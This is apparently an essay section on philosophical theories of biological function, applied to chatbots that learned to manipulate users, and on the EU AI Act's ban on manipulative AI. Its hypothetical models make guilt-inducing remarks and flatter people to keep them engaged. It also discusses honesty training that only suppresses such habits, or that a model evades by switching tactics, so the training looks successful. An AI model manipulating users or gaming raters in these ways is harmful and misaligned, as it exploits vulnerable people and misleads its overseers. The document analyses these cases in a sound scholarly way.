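Past selection can't be undone, so an etiological theory may attribute functions to traits that have lost them. In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) give the example of the human appendix, which they call a vestigial trait, a relic of earlier selection. It evolved because it housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, which people no longer need to do. If any past selection is enough for a function, the appendix still has the function of housing those bacteria, but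 biologists treat vestigial traits as standard examples of traits without functions.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, raise the same difficulty about ostrich wings, which are now used for balance and display, and about human wisdom teeth. In about a quarter of people, these teeth can grow in crooked or get stuck in the jaw. If a trait counted as functional simply because it came from ancestors in which it was useful, these teeth would be as functional as healthy ones. García-Valdecasas and Deacon aim this criticism at the simplest etiological theories, not at those that require selection for a particular effect.

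In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed a remedy called the modern history theory. According to Schwartz's *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999), the theory holds that an effect of a trait is its function only if the trait exists now partly because selection favoured it for that effect in the recent past. The appendix fails this test, and a penguin's flippers fail it for flying.

In *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, Griffiths suggests defining "recent" by how long a useless trait would be expected to take to degenerate, given the mutation rate and population size. That might be a short time for bacteria and a very long one for elephants.

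Schwartz objects that useful traits can persist without any recent selection for what they do. There may have been no variation for selection to act on, or the variants may have died out for some other reason. Birds with feathers worse for flying, for example, might die of cold before they ever try to fly. He also describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a gene in mice to study its role in the immune system. Most of the mice died during development or just after birth, apparently because the gene also matters to the growth of blood vessels. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its work in the embryo, even though the immune system needs it too. If functions depended on recent selection, biologists could rarely be sure that pumping was a function of the heart.

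Schwartz instead separates the two requirements. Selection must have favoured the trait for an effect at some time, perhaps long ago, and the trait must recently have been useful because it had that effect. The heart meets both requirements, whether or not any badly pumping hearts have appeared recently, and the appendix still does not.

### How much honesty training is enough?

A model's weights do not change while it is in service, so the guilt-inducing habit cannot degenerate during two years on a server, but it can during later training. Suppose the company retrains the made-up model that learned to flatter in 53% of its replies, this time for honesty, and raters approve 50% of the flattering replies and 60% of the informative ones. The odds of flattery then fall by a sixth in each round, and flattery drops below 1% of replies after 26 rounds.

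However, whether an old function lapses depends less on the amount of later training than on whether that training tests the habit. Suppose the honesty training consisted entirely of arithmetic questions, and the AI gave no flattering answers to them. In this simple model, flattery elsewhere would still be at 53% after a thousand rounds, because it never had a chance to fail in training. In a real network, the training would probably change other replies too, but nobody could say in advance by how much.

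The theories give different results for the model trained on arithmetic. The model flatters as much as ever, but on Godfrey-Smith's theory flattery loses its function once the original training is no longer recent, because nothing since has favoured flattery for its effect. On Griffiths's measure, the arithmetic training does not count as a new period, because even a useless habit would have survived it. The original training is still the last time flattery could have disappeared, so flattery keeps its function. It also keeps its function on Schwartz's theory if it still pleases users and their approval still helps keep the model in service.

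Griffiths's and Schwartz's results seem better here, since the habit still affects users in the way that made it common. But they disagree about the guilt-inducing remark that users have learned to ignore. If the company has not trained the model since then, the remark keeps its function by Griffiths's measure, but on Schwartz's theory it loses that function once it has been useless for long enough.

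If the honesty training did test the habit, recent selection has worked against it, and any remaining guilt-inducing remarks are left over from the original training. On the modern history theory, they are vestigial, like the appendix.

### Removed or only suppressed

A polite answer to a goodbye is weak evidence that the old habit is gone. Nief and colleagues' student model preferred wolves but hardly mentioned them when the system prompt gave it another name, so a company that tested it only under that name would have missed the preference. An honesty test that always uses the same prompt could miss dishonesty in the same way.

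Similarly, some of Masud and Shefa's compressed models lost most of their preference for pandas while its basis in the weights stayed almost intact. Both experiments show that a model can give few unwanted replies while most of the habit's basis in the weights remains. Neither experiment retrained a model for honesty, so they do not show how often such training only suppresses a habit.

A more informative test is to reward the old habit again and time its return. In the made-up model, the habit consists only of the share of replies that flatter. After honesty training cut that share to 1%, training with the original approval rates would take about 16 rounds to bring it back to half, twice as many as the first training took to raise it from 10% to 53%. If a real model that should behave this way got there in two rounds, the honesty training must have left something behind that the 1% rate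 did not reflect. The researchers would also need a control model that flattered just as rarely but had never learned the habit, to check whether any such model would learn to flatter that fast.

When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model more flattering, it restored an earlier version instead of training the new one to stop. The added flattery was never in the restored weights, so no suppressed remnant of it could return. A company that corrects a model by further training cannot be as confident that the behavior won't come back.

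If the habit is only suppressed, an etiological theorist can still assign the old function to part of the network. That part tends towards guilt-inducing replies because such replies once kept users talking. Another part, added by the honesty training, stops those replies from reaching anyone. One model may then contain a mechanism for inducing guilt and another for preventing it, each with its own history. If the prevention fails, the chatbot again makes a remark that exists because of its effect on people. On a propensity theory, the suppressed part has no function while the prevention holds in normal use, because it contributes nothing to keeping the model in service.

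For the chatbot that induces guilt only when users say goodbye in Latin, the result depends on more than how rarely this happens. A rare behaviour can still be useful, as a bee's sting is. If the remark appeared only when users were about to cancel their subscriptions, it could be just as rare and still do a great deal to keep the model in service. A remark triggered by Latin probably doesn't do this, so a propensity theorist can regard it as a leftover. A user who says "vale" and then feels too guilty to leave may disagree. The chatbot made the remark to her because similar remarks kept earlier users from leaving, and it has now kept her from leaving too, so it meets the explanation condition if it bypassed her judgement.

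### Failed attempts

The user leaves both when she ignores the first chatbot's remark and when the retrained chatbot says "Good night". Yet it seems natural to say that only the first chatbot is still trying to stop her. Millikan explains the difference through two kinds of verb. Some require success, so if you try to bump someone with your elbow and miss, you have not bumped them. Others, such as "fishing", "hunting" and "fleeing", name a behaviour by its purpose, so a man can fish all day and catch nothing.

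"Manipulate" usually works like "bump" in that it requires an effect. If the user shrugs off the remark, the chatbot has not manipulated her, and the explanation condition does not apply because there was no influence. But the remark can still be an attempt at manipulation, just as the man is fishing even if he catches nothing, because its function is to hold her. If the habit has really gone, the retrained chatbot no longer makes such attempts.

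Etiological theories have the advantage of being able to draw this distinction. On a propensity theory, the ignored remark has no function once wary users are the normal surroundings, and it is then hard to say what distinguishes it from a harmless verbal tic. A theorist who defines attempts by intentions can draw the distinction, but only for systems that have intentions.

A chatbot that predicts its users' reactions can make a different kind of attempt to manipulate them. Suppose it gives Maya a guilt-inducing reply because it scores that reply as the most likely to keep her chatting, but she laughs and closes the window. The attempt failed because the prediction was wrong, but choosing the reply for its predicted effect was still an attempt, and would have been even if no guilt-inducing remark had ever worked before.

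Such a chatbot is also less likely to keep failing. Once Maya has written that she finds its guilt-inducing remarks ridiculous, it tries to keep her with a joke or a cliffhanger instead. Honesty training could have the same effect if the people rating the replies penalised guilt and overlooked the cliffhangers. Counting guilt-inducing remarks before and after would then make the training look completely successful. Telling the model different things about its users, as in the test for planning, would better show whether it had stopped trying to keep them.

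## The same model put to a new use

Unlike honesty training, putting a model to a new use can leave its weights unchanged. Suppose the company behind the reaction-trained chatbot publishes its weights, and another company, Alder, downloads them and sells the model to programmers as a coding assistant. When a programmer types that she is done for the day, the assistant makes her feel guilty for leaving, as the chatbot did with people who used it for companionship.

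Birch does the reverse. It downloads a coding model and runs it as a companion for people who live alone. Programmers had approved of answers that ended by offering a next step, such as writing the tests, because these offers were usually useful, so the model learned to make them. The companion keeps this habit, and at one in the morning it offers to explain what a user's sister really meant by her last message. The user stays up to hear the explanation and then accepts the next offer.

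On an etiological theory, the guilt-inducing habit in Alder's assistant keeps its old function because a copy inherits the history of its habits. If the assistant's remark makes the programmer feel too guilty to log off, it can also meet the explanation condition. The offers in Birch's companion have a history of helping programmers, and their influence on lonely people does not explain how the model came to make them.

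A critic could argue that the function of the offers in Birch's case was always to get another message out of the user, and that lonely people are just new users on whom they work. The programmers' ratings would help to decide whether this is right. If programmers approved pointless offers as readily as useful ones, rather than only the useful ones, then training selected the offers for prolonging the exchange.

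Bigelow and Pargetter think that a structure that serves no purpose gains a function when the environment changes and it starts to help its bearer. By the same reasoning, if keeping lonely people talking helps to keep the model in service, Birch's offers can have that function from the day of the launch. But if programmers find the guilt-inducing remarks of Alder's assistant irritating and switch to another product, the remarks no longer help the model, and on a propensity theory they lose their function.

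### Which surroundings are natural for software?

These results assume that a coding app is the natural habitat of Alder's model and a companion app that of Birch's. Bigelow and Pargetter accept that people may disagree about what a creature's natural habitat is, and point out that many useful scientific concepts contain a similar variable. They call the notion "ambivalent" for domestic animals. A sheep with very heavy wool might die on a mountain where nobody shears it, but on a farm it is kept for that wool. A model's natural habitat is ambivalent in the same way, but its owners can change its surroundings more quickly, even in an afternoon.

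One option is to let a running copy's function depend on its surroundings. If one company runs a companion app and a coding app from a single server, the same weights could then have a persuasive function in one browser window but not in the next. This is odd but not absurd, since a knife can be a weapon in one room and a kitchen tool in another.

Another option is to define a model's natural habitat as the surroundings in which most of its copies are running. If the original companion app has ten million users and Alder has 50,000, the natural habitat of Alder's model is among lonely people it never talks to. The function of its remarks would change if the companion app went bankrupt, even if Alder, its model and its customers stayed the same.

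Treating the surroundings in which Alder's model was trained as its habitat would make the habitat stable, but the model's function would again depend on its history, as Garson suspected in the case of the polar bear. Letting the old habitat count only for a while is no easier, since it is hard to say how long that should be for a model whose use changed in a single day.

A habit's surroundings also include the rest of the software, just as an organ's include the rest of the body. Suppose Alder's app ends each session with a button, so the model never receives a goodbye and its guilt-inducing habit does nothing. Whether the habit would do something in normal software depends on whether "normal" means coding apps or companion apps, so the same choice has to be made again about the software.

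### Which rate is the model's tendency?

Suppose a model uses a manipulative tactic in 30% of its conversations with lonely users and in 1% of its conversations with everyone else. If half of its conversations are with lonely users, the overall rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 1%, or 15.5%. If only 2% are, the rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%, even though the model's weights are the same.

Neither figure is a property of the model alone. A drug might make 30% of people with a certain gene ill and 1% of people without it. Those two rates describe the drug. The average rate also depends on how many patients have the gene, so it would be higher in a country where the gene was common, even though the drug was the same. Bigelow and Pargetter make the related point that frequencies are evidence for propensities but may not match them.

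The separate rates are averages too, since "lonely users" covers people who write in very different ways, and a line in the system prompt may change how the model treats all of them. A full description of the model's tendency would give the probability of the tactic for every possible input. But even with that description, a propensity theorist could not tell whether the tactic has a function, because that depends on whether it helps the model stay in service, which depends partly on the mix of users.

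Suppose each use of the tactic on a lonely user earns the company €2, because the user renews a subscription, and each use on anyone else costs it €2, because the user complains or leaves.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Half of users lonely | 2% of users lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on lonely users | 150 | 6 |
| Uses on other users | 5 | 9.8 |
| Overall rate | 15.5% | 1.6% |
| Effect on income | +€290 | −€7.60 |

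The tactic helps the company in one deployment and hurts it slightly in the other. It breaks even when about 3.2% of users are lonely. If the company keeps whatever helps it, the tactic has a function only above that share. Yet a lonely user faces the same 30% risk in either deployment.

An auditor can also miss manipulation when the overall rate is low. If she reads 50 random conversations from the deployment with few lonely users, she has about a 45% chance of seeing no manipulation. She would do better to look separately at users who seem lonely, particularly since Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to target just 2% of users.

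The model can also change its mix of users. Suppose 2% of Alder's users are lonely at first, nobody new joins, and each month 5% of the lonely users and 20% of the others leave. After a year, about 14% of the remaining users are lonely, and the overall rate has risen from 1.6% to 5%. A persuasive model can therefore help create the conditions in which its persuasion works, unlike a polar bear's fur, which does not make the Arctic colder.

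### Functions that come from deployment

Alder's managers might think that both theories miss the obvious answer, which is that the model's function is to write code because they deployed it to do that. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, develops a theory of this kind. Its subject is metasemantics, the study of what gives words or inner states their meaning, and in particular whether a language model's internal states represent things such as grapefruits and governments or only words. On one influential approach, a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about.

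Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such functions come from training, particularly fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers. They suggest, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board. On this view, the states would presumably keep that function if somebody later used the model for another purpose.

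The abstract instead proposes that an AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do so. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training rewarded it only for predicting the next token.

The functions of a model's parts are harder to establish, because engineers do not write the parts by hand and often do not know what they do. According to the abstract, Hurshman (2024) concludes that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, since the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. People would then have given the model a purpose without giving one to the mechanisms that achieve it.

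The abstract tries to close the gap with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but the abstract contends that forming them was still the minerals' function, because the plates contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. In general, a part has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody has any beliefs about the part.

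Bigelow and Pargetter give a similar example. Toolmakers may copy the shape of a good hammer for generations, knowing only that hammers like it work well. The shape still has its function, even though the toolmakers don't realise that it gives the hammer balance.

Both examples count against Hurshman's requirement, but an etiological theorist can explain them too. The toolmakers kept copying the shape because balanced hammers worked, and if Roman builders kept their recipe because earlier harbours had lasted, the minerals also have a history of success. A better test would be the first batch of concrete anyone mixed for use in the sea. If its minerals already had the function of forming plates, that function came from the builders' purpose. People probably have less firm intuitions about that batch than about the harbours.

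A part with a deployment function malfunctions if it stops making its usual contribution, because the system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do. Role functions in Cummins's sense have no such standard. The abstract also argues that deployment functions suit interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models. These researchers usually want to know how a model performs the tasks people now use it for, regardless of what its training once stabilised.

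### A deployer who does not know

The abstract is about what models represent, so using this theory to judge manipulation extends it. One can treat a habit as part of the system and ask whether it contributes to the purpose people deploy the system for. In Alder's assistant, guilt-inducing remarks do not help anyone write code, so they have no deployment function there. In Birch's companion, the late-night offers help keep subscribers, so they have a deployment function if that is why Birch runs it.

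Suppose that nobody at Birch has noticed what the offers do to people. Birch did not deploy the companion to manipulate anyone, so the companion as a whole has no manipulative deployment function. But if the offers keep subscribers by bypassing their judgement, the habit has the function of doing so, just as the minerals had the function of forming plates. On Hurshman's view, the habit could not have this function, because Birch is unaware of the effect.

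The theory's verdict is more lenient when the deployer has a better purpose. Suppose a charity runs the same companion only to keep people company until they fall asleep. The charity's users lose as much sleep to the offers as Birch's do, but because the offers work against the charity's purpose, they have no function in its version and may even count as a defect.

A chatbot deployed for a good purpose can still have a bad function. Suppose a teacher sets up a free chatbot to teach French. Unknown to her, it makes learners feel ashamed when they try to end a lesson, and they learn more French as a result. The shaming contributes to her purpose, so it has a deployment function, although she would be horrified to find out. This seems reasonable, because the chatbot is achieving her purpose by means she would never have chosen.

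It is less clear whose purposes should count when they differ. A lonely programmer might use Alder's assistant for company in the evenings. The definition includes what people use a system for, so the assistant then has the function of keeping him company. If its guilt-inducing remarks help by prolonging the conversation, his own use has given a function to the habit that manipulates him. A deployer's purpose might outweigh a user's, but that would need an argument. The definition also includes what people design a system for. If the original company's purpose still counts after Alder has downloaded the weights, the theory also depends on history, though on past intentions rather than past success.

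A deployment function alone does not satisfy the explanation condition. Birch's offers may serve its business even if that is not why they are there. The same was true of the homework chatbot's closing remark before the company kept it for its effect. Klenk's indifference view can use deployment functions more directly, since its test is whether a function of affecting people explains the influence.

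### The ban in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal if it meets four conditions.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have done.
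4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition suggests that somebody must have a purpose, but "or the effect" in the third suggests that nobody needs one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) takes "purposefully" to imply that absolute proof of a manipulative purpose is expected, and objects that the Act therefore misses language models that persuade people by sounding plausible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate.

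The European Commission also takes the broader view. Its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Under the guidelines, the provider, the deployer and the system don't have to intend any harm, and the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it.

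The Commission gives two examples of how a system may learn manipulative techniques. The training data may contain many instances of them, or manipulation may help the system do well in training on human feedback. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first example. These are roughly the histories of the imitator and the reaction-trained chatbot, and the Commission treats them alike.

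The phrase "objectively aim" is close to the philosophers' notion of function, but the Commission does not explain it further. An etiological theorist could take a technique's aim to be the effect for which training selected it, while a propensity theorist could take it to be what the technique now tends to achieve. The Commission includes techniques learned from training data, which fits the propensity reading more easily, or else a broad etiological theory on which models inherit functions from human writers.

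### Purpose, effect and training history

"Objective" in the third condition refers to purpose as well. The Commission says the objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, which may pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed. It distinguishes the objective from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider states in instructions and sales material. Alder therefore could not avoid the ban just by calling its product a coding assistant.

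This part of the ban applies to a distorting "effect" as well as a distorting purpose. The Commission says that intent by the provider or deployer is sufficient but not necessary. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as there are good indications that the technique is likely to cause it. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot pushes vulnerable users into extreme exercise without rest or water. It would fall under the ban even if its provider meant only to encourage healthy habits. Such likely effects are close to what a propensity theorist calls a tendency, though the law covers effects on people whether or not those effects keep the model in service.

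The Commission also addresses the problem of the user mix. It says authorities should normally ask how a technique would affect an average individual in the group it targets, but may consider specific individuals when the average is hard to use, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. Authorities could therefore consider Birch's lonely users separately, however few there were. The Commission takes consumer law as a guide here, and in consumer law the average consumer is not a statistical concept, so no authority would have to choose between 15.5% and 1.6%.

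The harm requirement also depends on effects, and it excludes many cases. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A programmer who works half an hour late because of Alder's assistant has probably not suffered significant harm. Birch's companion is more likely to meet the requirement, since one of the Commission's examples is a companionship app that makes users emotionally dependent and might lead to suicidal behaviour. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that, on one reading, the ban would have covered a Belgian case involving a chatbot called Eliza.

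None of the four conditions requires a particular training history. History can still be evidence, because authorities consider whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm. If training records showed that guilt-inducing replies won the highest ratings, a provider would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Birch would have a weak defence if it pleaded ignorance, because it could have tested its companion on people who lived alone. The publisher of the coding model may have had less reason to expect its model to be used as a companion. Publishing weights under an open-source licence gives no general exemption from Article 5.

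History might matter most to an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental". The Commission says such behaviour does not count as purposefully manipulative if the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely, but it does not define "incidental". If the word means that training never selected the behaviour for its effect on people, Birch's offers are incidental and Alder's guilt-inducing remarks are not. If it means that the behaviour plays no part in how the product now works, the reverse is true.

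### Later changes and enforcement

The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The guidelines call for a narrow reading of the bans because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A court could therefore give "purposefully" a stricter meaning.

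Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 and added new prohibitions to the Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that these prohibitions cover non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, and began to apply on 2 December. Legal 500 still lists manipulative and deceptive techniques among the banned practices and mentions no change to that ban.

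The EU's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the prohibitions on 2 August 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* explains. Early actions concerned other matters. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August, were about the security of general-purpose models, their training data and copyright. Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’* reports that in October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Italy's data protection authority acted against a companion service, Character.AI, in July 2026, but it relied on data protection law, as Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* shows.

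Two proposals would address companions and persuasive design more directly. The Commission proposed one of them, the KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. Compliance would again depend on a likely effect. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time, and where engagement ends and dependence begins.

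The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the consumer directive that the Commission used to interpret "material distortion". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *European Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces likely to manipulate consumers. It would also list some practices as unfair in all circumstances, including persistently asking people to reconsider a decision. A chatbot that keeps pleading with a customer who is trying to cancel comes close to that description. A regulator would not have to show that a listed practice was liable to influence anyone, or how a model had learned it.
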